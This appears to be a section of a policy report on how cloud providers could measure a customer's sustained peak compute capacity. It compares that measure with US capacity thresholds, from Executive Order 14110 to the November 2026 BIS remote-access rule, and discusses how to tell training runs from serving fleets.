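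Some machines need no such analysis. Google Cloud separates "clustered" GPU machines, which it can place close together on a special network, from "general" ones, which use its standard network. A provider can treat each general machine as its own domain.

### Converting chips to operations per second

Chip counts are fine for comparing customers who rent the same model of chip. For anyone else, the provider multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's peak rate and adds up the results. If n_k(t) is the number of chips of type k that the customer holds in domain d at time t, and r_k is the peak rate of one such chip, then

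C_d(t) = n_1(t) × r_1 + n_2(t) × r_2 + …

is the customer's capacity in that domain in FLOP/s. All the rates must refer to the same number format. They must also treat sparsity alike. NVIDIA's headline rate for the H100 with 16-bit numbers is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but it assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Ordinary training does not work that way, and the usable peak is about 10^15. Using the headline rate for one chip and the ordinary rate for another would distort the comparison by a factor of two.

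When a domain contains several generations of chips, the sum of their peak rates overstates what they can do together. For example, 12,000 H100s at about 10^15 FLOP/s each and 8,000 GB300s at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each add up to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. But in synchronous training every chip waits for the slowest, so if each gets the same share of the work, the 20,000 chips can do no more than 20,000 H100s would, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A developer can recover some of the difference by giving the faster chips more work. The provider should still record the sum as an upper limit, along with the number of chips of each type.

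### The sustained peak

The last two steps are to choose a minimum duration, W, and to take the maximum. The sustained peak is

P(W) = max_d max_s min_{s ≤ t ≤ s+W} C_d(t)

and the formula is easiest to read from the right. For one domain d and one starting time s, take the lowest capacity at any moment between s and s + W. This is the level that the customer held throughout the window. Then slide the window along to every possible starting time and keep the highest such level. Finally, do the same for every domain and keep the largest result.

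Suppose a customer holds 6,000, 9,000, 9,000, 7,000 and 9,000 chips in one domain on five successive days. Its sustained peak is 9,000 for a window of two days, 7,000 for three or four days, and 6,000 for five. The sustained peak never rises as the window gets longer. Multiplying it by the window length gives the minimum total chip-time the customer must have held, which is 28,000 chip-days for the four-day window.

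The formula would have missed Llama 3.1 405B's training run if it had used the strict minimum of active capacity. The run was interrupted about every three hours, so its lowest active capacity over any full day would have been close to zero. Allocated capacity avoids this problem because the machines stay assigned to the customer during a crash. A provider that wants to use active capacity can replace the strict minimum with the highest level that the customer held for at least 90% of the window. Llama's run would normally pass because its productive time was above 90%. The same rule prevents a customer from resetting the clock by switching everything off for one minute a day.

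Averaging chip use over the window would also limit the effect of crashes, but it can hide differences in peak use. A customer that uses 16,000 chips for five days and none for the next five has the same ten-day average as one that uses 8,000 throughout.

A short window picks up many harmless events. Customers test new clusters at full size for a few hours, and a customer that replaces 10,000 old chips with 10,000 new ones may hold both sets for a day while it moves its work across. A long window misses short runs. With W set to seven days, a provider would overlook a customer that takes 20,000 chips for five days, and with W set to 30 days, it would overlook Beam's pre-training, which took 21.9 days. A long window also delays the answer, because a provider can't confirm that a customer has held its chips for 30 days until the 30 days are over. If the capacity is reserved, though, the provider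 can see in advance how long the customer intends to keep it.

One upper limit on W is the shortest time in which a customer could complete a run of the size that matters. That time is X/R, where X is the size of the run in operations and R is the number of operations per second that the provider's largest domain can deliver in practice. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, R is 4 × 10^19, and a run of 10^26 operations takes at least 29 days. With 100,000 GB300s at the same utilisation, it takes at least 13 days. The longest safe window therefore shrinks as clusters get faster. It shrinks further if developers switch providers partway through a run, as in the earlier example with 15 days at each. A very short window does little to detect complete runs earlier, because a customer would need more than 11 million H100s to do 10^26 operations in six hours.

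A provider can calculate P(W) for windows of an hour, a day, a week and a month from the same log. The one-hour figure shows early on that a customer has a large cluster, and the longer-window figures show whether the customer has kept it.

### One customer, several peaks

An invented customer rents 34,000 H100s for 30 days. Of these, 20,000 are in one cluster with a fast network, 8,000 are in a cluster in another region, and 6,000 are in 750 scattered eight-chip servers with ordinary connections between them. The customer starts all the machines on the first day, so its reserved and allocated capacity are the same. In the large cluster, one job uses 16,000 chips for five days, and a few days later a test uses all 20,000 for six hours. The large cluster is otherwise idle, while the 8,000 chips in the other region answer users' requests all month.

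| What the provider counts | Minimum duration | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| All allocated chips, wherever they are | up to 30 days | 34,000 |
| Allocated chips in the largest domain | up to 30 days | 20,000 |
| Active chips in the busiest domain | up to 6 hours | 20,000 |
| Active chips in the busiest domain | over 6 hours and up to 5 days | 16,000 |
| Active chips in the busiest domain | over 5 days and up to 30 days | 8,000 |

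The customer controls 34,000 chips, but no ordinary training run could use all of them. It could have trained one model on 20,000 chips at any time during the month, so 20,000 is the best figure for deciding whether to question the customer. Its longest large job used 16,000 chips, which makes that the best figure for reconstructing what happened. The 8,000 chips in the last row belong to a different cluster, which trained nothing. A provider that counted only active chips and set W to a week would have missed the training job it was looking for.

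The test matters less than its size suggests, because it uses about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, compared with 2.8 × 10^24 for the five-day job. Both figures assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

The result also depends on the earlier steps. If the customer had rented the large cluster through two subsidiaries, with 10,000 chips each, and the provider had not joined their accounts, the largest allocated peak would have been 10,000 chips. If the 8,000 chips in the other region had been GB300s instead of H100s, their capacity would have been 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than the 1.6 × 10^19 of the 16,000 H100s in the five-day training job. The one-day peak in active capacity would then have come from the cluster that serves users, even though that cluster has half as many chips as the training job. A provider should therefore convert chips to operations per second before it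 looks for the maximum, and should record which domain the maximum came from.

### Errors that honest customers cause

Companies often reserve more than they use because they expect to grow or worry that chips will be scarce. Peak reserved capacity can therefore stay high for months while the machines sit idle. The provider can spot this by comparing the number of machines reserved with the number deployed.

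Spare machines cause a smaller error. Google Cloud handles failures of clustered GPUs in one of two ways, depending on the type of machine. In "managed mode", Google replaces faulty machines and holds back part of the reserved capacity to do so. In "all-capacity mode", the customer gets all the reserved capacity and handles failures itself. Two customers with reservations of equal size may therefore be able to deploy different numbers of chips. Reflection's spares were busy with other work, so even a measurement of active capacity would have included them. An error of an eighth, as in Reflection's case, matters only for customers close to a threshold.

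Resellers can cause much larger errors, in either direction. A reseller that rents 20,000 chips and divides them equally among 40 start-ups looks like one customer with a frontier-sized cluster. If a developer rents 5,000 chips from each of four resellers supplied by the same provider, the provider sees four medium-sized customers. In the network records, 40 isolated groups of 500 chips suggest many separate customers, while heavy traffic between the four resellers' machines suggests a single customer. To find out who the customers are, the provider has to ask the resellers. Rules that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers, as Heim and colleagues describe.

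A provider can't directly see the jobs a customer runs on bare-metal machines. With virtual machines, the provider usually runs a layer of software beneath the customer's system and can take measurements from it. Oracle's bare-metal machines are dedicated hardware without that layer, and Heim and colleagues rate accelerator utilisation and operation counts as difficult to collect on such machines. The provider still knows which servers the customer has, for how long and on which network, so it can measure allocated capacity as well as it can for any other customer. To measure active capacity, it would have to rely on signs it can observe from outside, such as power draw and network traffic. If the invented customer had rented its large cluster as bare metal and the provider had no such readings, the records would show 20,000 chips for the whole month, but not the five-day job or the six-hour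 test.

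## Where to set the threshold

A provider needs a threshold to compare with a customer's peak capacity. It can derive one by choosing a size of training run that matters, deciding how long a developer might take to complete it, and calculating the smallest cluster that could finish in that time. US lawmakers and regulators have also written several capacity thresholds since 2023, ranging from the equivalent of about 760 NVIDIA H100 chips to about 100,000.

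### The smallest cluster that could finish in time

Rearranging the formula for cumulative compute gives the number of chips a run requires. If the run takes C operations, each chip has a peak rate p, and the run achieves utilisation u, then a developer who wants to finish within time T needs at least

N = C / (p × u × T)

chips. Take a run of 10^26 operations on H100s, in 90 days, at 34% utilisation. An H100's peak for ordinary 16-bit training, without the sparsity trick, is about 989 × 10^12 operations per second. At 34% it performs 3.4 × 10^14, which over 90 days comes to 2.6 × 10^21 operations per chip. Dividing 10^26 by that gives about 38,000 chips.

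Heim and colleagues gave around 60,000 chips for the same inputs, but those inputs give 38,000, so this section uses 38,000. We can only guess at the reason for the gap. Their figure implies a lower peak speed than NVIDIA quotes for any version of the H100. The slower version that plugs into a standard server slot peaks at about 756 × 10^12 operations per second and would explain only part of the gap, since the run would then need 50,000 chips. A 60-day run fits better, since it would take about 57,000 chips at the full H100 speed, and Heim and Egan had used 60 days in their comment to the Commerce Department a few months earlier. The higher figure may instead include an allowance for chips that are broken or waiting, because 60,000 chips working 64% of the time do as much as 38,000 working all the time.

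A threshold of 38,000 chips would still be a poor choice for catching runs of 10^26 operations, because a developer could rent 30,000 and train for 115 days instead. To catch nearly every run of that size, the provider has to base the threshold on the longest run and highest utilisation it considers plausible. Epoch AI put the longest worthwhile run at 8.6 months, and Meta's best utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B was 43%. With those two values, the run needs only about 10,400 H100s. At 14.2 months, the upper end of Epoch's interval, it needs 6,300. Less efficient developers would need more chips (93,000 for the 90-day run at the 14% that Reflection achieved overall with Beam), but a provider can't rely on its customers being inefficient.

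Multiplying both sides of the formula by p turns the minimum into a rate:

N × p = C / (u × T).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the chip, so one threshold can cover customers with different hardware. For a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold is 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s under the 90-day assumptions and about 10^19 FLOP/s under the cautious ones.

The cautious threshold would have flagged Beam's pre-training cluster, which had a peak of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, although the run used only a thirtieth of 10^26 operations. The provider would have had to ask Reflection to learn that the run would last about three weeks. A false alarm like this seems tolerable if it leads to a phone call, but much less so if it leads to a licence application, so the right threshold depends on what happens to a customer who crosses it.

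### Three texts with the same number

The first American capacity line appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to make organisations report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, along with its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. ("Transitively" means that a chain of links is enough. If machine A connects to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster.)

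Another clause of the order concerned cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. Its interim test covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the customer used a cluster that met the definition above. This would have excluded slow runs with a large total and brief runs on an enormous cluster. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, specified that this computing rate was "without sparsity", raised the network-speed threshold to more than 300 Gbit/s, and dropped the reference to a single data center. Companies would have reported every quarter. BIS never finalised the proposal, and the executive order behind it has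 been revoked.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 with the same compute threshold of 10^20 operations per second and the older network threshold of 100 Gbit/s, again without requiring the cluster to be at a single site. The bill would have required anyone operating such a cluster to identify customers, ask about their business purpose, assess whether they intended to train a model covered by the bill, and be able to shut down their resources promptly. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the state's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, omitted the customer checks.

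SB 1047 came closest to a check on individual customers, but it didn't say how much capacity a customer had to use at once. Cluster size determined which operators had duties, and those duties began when a customer used "compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model". For a new model, "covered" meant that training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. By the formula, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 11 months, and 1,000 would take over nine years. Either cluster is "sufficient" given enough time, so without a value for T, an operator couldn't tell on the first day whether it had to check a customer.

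The 10^20 threshold is also ambiguous, because none of the three texts specifies a number format. With 16-bit numbers, a cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach it. With 8-bit numbers, each chip does twice as many operations, so 51,000 are enough. If the headline 8-bit rate with sparsity counts, which only the 2024 proposal ruled out, 25,000 are enough. The 38,000 chips that could do 10^26 operations in 90 days would have crossed the threshold only if that last rate counted.

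On the 16-bit reading, the capacity threshold is high relative to the threshold for total operations. A cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, running at 34% utilisation, needs only 34 days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer willing to train for longer could have reached that total with a smaller cluster that stayed under the capacity threshold. This mattered less for the order's main reporting duty, which had a separate trigger for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would have mattered a good deal for the cloud clause, which required a run to meet both conditions.

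The change from 100 to 300 Gbit/s may have had little effect. It is unclear from the texts whether the limit applies per chip or per machine. A server with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, often has 200 Gbit/s per chip, or 1,600 in total, so it would exceed the higher limit only if the limit applies per machine. The H100 clusters described earlier have 400 Gbit/s per chip and exceed it either way. Dropping the single-site condition was the bigger change, since Meta already runs jobs across several buildings.

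### From shipped chips to rented ones

Export controls have also used capacity limits. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have limited how many advanced chips companies could ship abroad, measured by TPP, the operation rate times the bit length. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception that let any one recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Many countries also faced a national cap, which Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS could double a country's cap if its government committed to protecting the chips.

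An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so these limits come to about 1,700 and 50,000 H100s. Both limits applied to deliveries, regardless of whether a company rented all its imported chips to one customer or to a thousand. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Under guidance from the same month, exporters were to examine data centers above 10 megawatts more closely, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, 10 megawatts supports roughly 7,000 of them.

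These controls still largely did not cover renting. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the chips, became leading importers.

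### The rule of November 2026

An interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), now covers much of that business. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because the rule is interim final, companies have to comply while BIS considers the comments. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

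The new section, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that the data center receiving them "is providing or will provide access" to over 12 million aggregate TPP for the benefit of companies from certain countries. It takes 758 H100s to exceed that threshold. This is the only capacity threshold described here that is both binding today and based on what customers can use rather than what someone owns or imports.

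The restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's preamble extends the requirement to a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides the company with models. The last case has little to do with how many chips the restricted company itself controls. A supplier also can't easily plead ignorance, because if a data center refuses to explain its customer checks, the supplier is presumed to have known.

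Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP ratings of all the chips in a group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must combine the chips of separate restricted customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in one data center. Each has access to 1.6 million TPP, which requires no licence, but their combined 15.8 million exceeds the licensing threshold. The law firms' summaries differ on this, with Holland & Knight writing of "companies" and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) of a single company. If the combined reading is right, the threshold limits how much capacity a data center may provide to restricted customers as a group, regardless of any one customer's peak.

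TPP is a rating of the hardware, so the total doesn't depend on how long a customer has the chips. A customer with 800 H100s for a day has access to as much aggregate TPP as one that keeps them for a year. The words "will provide" suggest that a reservation counts before the customer starts any machines, and "access" suggests that idle chips count too. In the previous section's terms, that would be reserved or allocated capacity with no minimum duration. BIS could still decide otherwise after the comment period. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and on how capacity is added up.

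**Whether interconnect matters.** An operator has to add up the chips across "linked data centers", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The definition has no minimum bandwidth, unlike the earlier texts, which set 100 and 300 Gbit/s. An ordinary cloud region that shifts users' requests between two sites could therefore qualify as linked even if the connection is far too slow for training. Chips within a single data center count together whatever the network between them. The hypothetical customer in the previous section had 34,000 H100s in three groups, with 20,000 on its largest fast network. Under section 744.24, all 34,000 would count if the sites shared work in this way.

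Computing that a data center provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products or videos, doesn't require a licence if the company files a report. Computing in the United States doesn't require one either, because chips installed there have not been exported. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that data centers already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, although the rule doesn't define "significant volume" in that clause. A data center that lawfully imported its chips can also come under the rule later if it starts giving restricted customers access above the threshold.

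BIS also announced a new reading of an older provision, section 744.23(a)(3), which since 2023 has required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now says this has always included cases where such an entity is the main remote user, with more than 50% of a data center's total compute. If a Chinese company rents 400 of a site's 600 H100s, it has access to only 6.3 million TPP, about half the new threshold, but it uses two-thirds of the site's compute. On BIS's reading, the supplier needed a licence even before the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable, and Wiley says US export controls did not bar this kind of remote access before the new rule.

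### The lines side by side

The table converts each line to H100s at 989 × 10^12 operations per second and shows how long that many chips would take at 34% utilisation if all worked on one run. Figures are rounded.

| Line | Status | H100s | Days for 10^25 operations | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million aggregate TPP (section 744.24) | in force since 19 November 2026 | 758 | 454 | 4,540 |
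| 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year (AI Diffusion Rule) | never enforced, now rescinded | 1,700 | 203 | 2,030 |
| 10 megawatts (BIS guidance of May 2025) | a prompt for closer scrutiny, not a limit | 7,000 | 49 | 490 |
| 10^20 operations per second, 8-bit with sparsity (Executive Order 14110, SB 1047) | revoked; vetoed | 25,300 | 14 | 136 |
| 790 million TPP per country (AI Diffusion Rule) | never enforced, now rescinded | 49,900 | 7 | 69 |
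| 10^20 operations per second, 8-bit without sparsity (both of these and the 2024 proposal) | revoked; vetoed; never finalised | 50,500 | 7 | 68 |
| 10^20 operations per second, 16-bit without sparsity (the same three) | revoked; vetoed; never finalised | 101,000 | 3 | 34 |
| *For comparison: 10^26 operations in 90 days* | | 38,200 | 9 | 90 |

The two Diffusion Rule rows are less exact comparisons than the other rows, because a recipient could import its allowance every year and a country's chips would normally belong to many owners. The megawatt row depends on the power estimate. At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations per second is 133 times the capacity at the threshold in force.

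A customer just above 12 million TPP would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold can't be meant to identify frontier runs. The low figure makes more sense given that BIS presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, which require a licence to send even a small number of these chips to China. Compared with a rule that applies from the first chip, an allowance of 757 H100s per data center is fairly generous.

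A low threshold is also less burdensome when it applies only to customers the government has already singled out. Under Section 744.24, capacity matters only for customers who fail a test of headquarters and ownership. If every cloud customer with 758 H100s had to report, providers would have to question many ordinary companies, and regulators would learn little from most of the answers. A rule that covers everyone can select customers only by capacity, so its threshold has to be much higher.

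Finally, restricted customers can combine allowances. Fifty unconnected data centers could each provide 757 H100s without a licence, for a total of 37,850, almost exactly the number needed to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Ordinary synchronous training wouldn't work across them, but answering users' requests or generating training data would. A higher threshold would have raised that total by the same factor.

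Even at this level, the rule allows a customer to train a serious model. The H800s that DeepSeek used calculate as fast as H100s, so a customer with 757 H100s could supply DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours in about five months, compared with 56 days for the original run. If DeepSeek's figures are right, a restricted company could repeat the run in one foreign data center without crossing the 12 million line, as long as it isn't the main user there and the operator doesn't have to count other restricted customers with it.

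### How thresholds age

These thresholds are fixed, but the hardware changes every year or two, and it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach a given rate. Reaching 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers takes 101,000 H100s. NVIDIA's figures for its Rubin chips work out at 4 × 10^15 operations per second each in that format, four times an H100, so 25,000 of them are enough. With 8-bit numbers it takes 5,700 Rubin chips, and with the 4-bit numbers NVIDIA advertises for training, it takes 2,900, or about 40 racks. Faster chips account for a factor of four in the drop from 101,000 chips to 2,900, and the change of number format accounts for a factor of nearly nine.

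TPP only partly corrects for number format, so the number of chips needed to cross the threshold in section 744.24 shifts too. The National Law Review gives a TPP of 36,000 for NVIDIA's B200 and 54,000 for the later B300. Both chips perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. The B300's higher rating matches its faster 4-bit arithmetic, since TPP uses whichever format gives the largest product of speed and bit length. As a result, it takes 334 B200s to cross the 12 million threshold but only 223 B300s, even for a customer who trains in 16 bits and gains nothing from the faster 4-bit arithmetic.

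Rubin continues the pattern. Its TPP would be about 140,000, so 86 chips would cross the threshold, and two racks would be well over it. Those 86 chips have the same 8-bit capacity as 758 H100s, about 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, but less than half the 16-bit capacity. The threshold is therefore unchanged for anyone who trains in 8 bits but more than twice as strict for anyone who still trains in 16 bits.

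Renting by the whole rack also makes the threshold coarser. A company renting 72-chip GB300 racks stays under it with three, at 11.7 million TPP, and exceeds it with four. With Rubin, it stays under with one rack and exceeds the threshold with two. A provider could still rent out part of a rack, but that would give up some of the advantage of having 72 chips on one fast link.

Cluster performance has grown faster than chip performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. If each chip matched an H100 at 16 bits, Colossus had a peak of 2 × 10^20 operations per second,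 twice the 10^20 threshold in Executive Order 14110. At the same growth rate, the leading cluster would reach about 9 × 10^20 by November 2026. The paper projects 2 × 10^22 for June 2030, when the order's threshold would be half a percent of the largest system's peak.

Whether a regulator should raise the threshold to keep up with this trend depends on its aim. If the aim is to watch whoever is at the frontier, the threshold should rise by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or the reports will come mostly from companies far behind the leaders. If the aim is to notice anyone who could build a model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall over time, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. A fixed threshold is a compromise between the two aims, but nobody has chosen it deliberately. For a rule like section 744.24, the regulator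 should compare the threshold with what restricted companies can get elsewhere, including chips made in China, and that may change at a different pace.

Some of the American texts provided for revision. Executive Order 14110 required Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, and the AI Diffusion Rule required BIS to review the country caps every year, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub. The new rule will at least produce some of the data that a review would need. Shipments to US-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are exempt from a separate licence requirement only if the supplier reports each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), those reports include the chips' TPP, the quantity and the end users.

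A regulator could make the threshold easier to revise by publishing the assumptions behind it. The rule could state that 10^19 operations per second is the peak capacity needed to perform 10^26 operations in 8.6 months at 43% utilisation, in the number format used for training. Anyone could then see which assumption had gone out of date. If the longest plausible run shrank to four months, the threshold would rise to about 2.2 × 10^19 operations per second. If developers started training mostly in 4-bit numbers, the regulator would have to decide whether 10^26 4-bit operations should still count the same as 10^26 16-bit operations.

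## How to tell whether a large allocation is a training run

A customer with a peak above 10^19 operations per second holds enough chips for a frontier training run, but it may be using them to answer users' requests, run thousands of small experiments or simulate the climate. A customer that leases a whole data center for a year stays above the threshold every day, whatever it does there. A provider can narrow down the possibilities by checking how many of the chips work together on one job and whether their activity and power draw look like training.

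### DeepSeek's training run and its serving fleet

DeepSeek is a good test case because it has published figures for both training and serving on the same type of chip. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. R1 is a reasoning model with the same architecture, and in early 2025 DeepSeek described the fleet that served both models to the public. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the description and gives a peak of 278 servers, each with eight H800s, and an average of 226.75 servers during one 24-hour period. That is 2,224 GPUs at the peak and 1,814 on average.

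A provider that compared peak chip counts would therefore have ranked the serving fleet about 9% above the training run. Comparing the bills wouldn't have helped much either. 智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology news outlet, reported that the fleet cost $87,072 that day, which is exactly the daily cost of 1,814 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same price, training V3 cost $98,304 a day.

Training and serving differ in how the chips work together. DeepSeek serves its models from many separate groups of GPUs, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) explains. Groups of 32 GPUs process users' prompts (prefill), and groups of 144 generate the answers (decode). Each group splits the model's experts across its GPUs, so they exchange data at every layer, but one decode group never has to wait for another.

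In training, all 2,048 GPUs had to stay synchronized. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek divided the layers among 16 groups of GPUs and each layer's experts among 64 GPUs, so one complete set of experts took up 16 × 64 = 1,024 GPUs. The run held two such sets, which shared gradients at every step. The run's largest group was 14 times the size of the largest serving group.

| | Training V3 | Serving V3 and R1 |
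|---|---|---|
| H800 GPUs | 2,048 | 2,224 at peak, 1,814 on average |
| Cost per day at $2 per GPU-hour | $98,304 | $87,072 |
| Number format for most of the arithmetic | 8-bit | 8-bit |
| Network between servers | 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand | 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand |
| GPUs that share one layer's experts | 64 | 32 (prefill) or 144 (decode) |
| GPUs that have to keep pace with one another | 2,048 | 32 (prefill) or 144 (decode) |

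Group size distinguishes training from serving only if the provider measures the right group. Judged by expert traffic alone, which is among the heaviest on the network, serving would look like the larger job, with 144 GPUs against 64 for training. The physical network doesn't distinguish them either. DeepSeek's training servers had eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand cards each, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, and its serving servers use the same kind of link. At night, when fewer people use the service, DeepSeek moves some of the serving servers to research and training. The records of allocated chips and their positions in the network might not change. To notice the switch, a provider would need to know which chips are exchanging data and how regularly.

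Both of DeepSeek's peaks were around 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second at 16 bits, well below 10^19. The distinction should still hold at larger scale, because a company with ten times as many users can run ten times as many groups of the same size.

The groups of chips that serve a model together have grown, though. When Heim and Egan argued in 2023 that inference needs fast links only within small groups of chips, a group often fitted inside one server. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes outside developers reproducing DeepSeek's serving system on 12 servers with 96 H100s in total. The open-source serving project vLLM reports on similar deployments over InfiniBand in a commercial cloud. The newsletter SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all serve models this way. A customer's request for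 a fast network between servers is therefore now only weak evidence of training. Heim and Egan's point still holds if "small" now means a hundred chips or more.

Measuring the groups is harder than defining them. Prefill groups pass their work to decode groups, so a provider that joined any two servers that exchanged data might merge a whole serving fleet into one job. The provider needs to look at the amount and timing of the traffic, but its records may be too coarse for that. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, studied an 800-GPU cluster run by the Japanese cloud company SAKURA internet. They could not assign traffic to individual jobs using the network switches, which counted only the total passing through, but they could using counters on the servers' own network cards. In a job on 64 servers, the highest one-minute average on any port was 22.6 gigabytes per second,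 less than a quarter of the port's nominal capacity in both directions. Training sends data in bursts, which a one-minute average smooths out, so a provider shouldn't take modest average traffic as evidence against training.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines the two patterns in one job. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for this stage of Beam, of which about 1,750 to 2,100 exchanged gradients and the rest generated attempts at tasks. The total was about 70% higher than in pre-training, but the group that exchanged gradients was only about a third as large as in pre-training.

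All of Reflection's chips were helping to train a single model, but to a provider that looks only at group size, they would resemble a medium-sized training job next to a large serving fleet. That description would fit DeepSeek at night.

Frequent weight updates to the generating chips are one sign of a training run. Reinforcement learning has to send these chips updated weights throughout the run, whereas a company that serves a finished model loads its weights when it starts a server or releases a new version. A copy of Beam takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. If thousands of chips that supposedly serve users keep receiving a terabyte of data from the same training group, they are probably part of the training job. Companies may also update a served model often for ordinary reasons, so this pattern would justify asking the customer about it, but not concluding that the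 chips are being used for training.

The provider then has to decide which chip count to report. If it counts only the chips that exchange gradients, it understates the resources behind Beam's reinforcement learning by a factor of five or six. If it counts all the chips, it may mistake an ordinary service with a small training job attached for a very large run. It could record both counts, since the first measures the size of the customer's synchronous job and the second measures how much hardware may have contributed to the model.

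### What runs on large clusters

Several operators have published traces, which are logs of the size and duration of every job on a cluster. These traces show how small experiments and large runs share the same hardware.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 4,704 A100 GPUs between them, from March to August 2023. In the newer cluster, Kalos, pre-training accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of GPU time. Evaluation, which tests a model on sets of questions, accounted for 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time. The median job lasted two minutes. The laboratory served its models to users from a different cluster, so the trace has no serving jobs to compare with these.

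SAKURAONE shows the same imbalance on a smaller scale. A single project had all 800 of the cluster's H100s and used them to adapt two existing models, each with about 70 billion parameters, for Japanese medicine. Of the project's jobs, 76.9% ran on one eight-GPU server, but these used only 1.8% of GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more servers (at least 136 GPUs) were 3.3% of the total and used 73.3% of GPU time. Konishi and colleagues also found that jobs on 17 to 32 servers kept their chips busy for a median of 98.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% for single-server jobs. "Busy" here means only that the chip was running something, which is a much looser standard than utilisation measured as a share of peak speed.

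A provider should look at the customer's largest jobs, or at how GPU time divides among jobs of different sizes, because the typical job on either cluster would suggest that the customer did little besides small tests.

Some large clusters run mostly small jobs. The Shanghai paper compares its data with a 2020 trace from an Alibaba cluster that ran many kinds of machine-learning training and serving. That cluster had 6,742 GPUs, more than both Shanghai clusters combined, but jobs using one GPU or less took up over 68% of its GPU time, compared with less than 2% in Shanghai. A raw GPU count would have ranked Alibaba's cluster first, even though its GPUs were also older and slower.

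Scientific computing also keeps thousands of accelerators occupied. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers a month of jobs on Perlmutter, an American public supercomputer with 7,168 A100s. After cleaning, which removed jobs under three minutes, the data contained 75,703 jobs, 85% of which used a single four-GPU server. The same cutoff would have excluded more than half of the jobs in Shanghai, so the two sets of job counts are not directly comparable.

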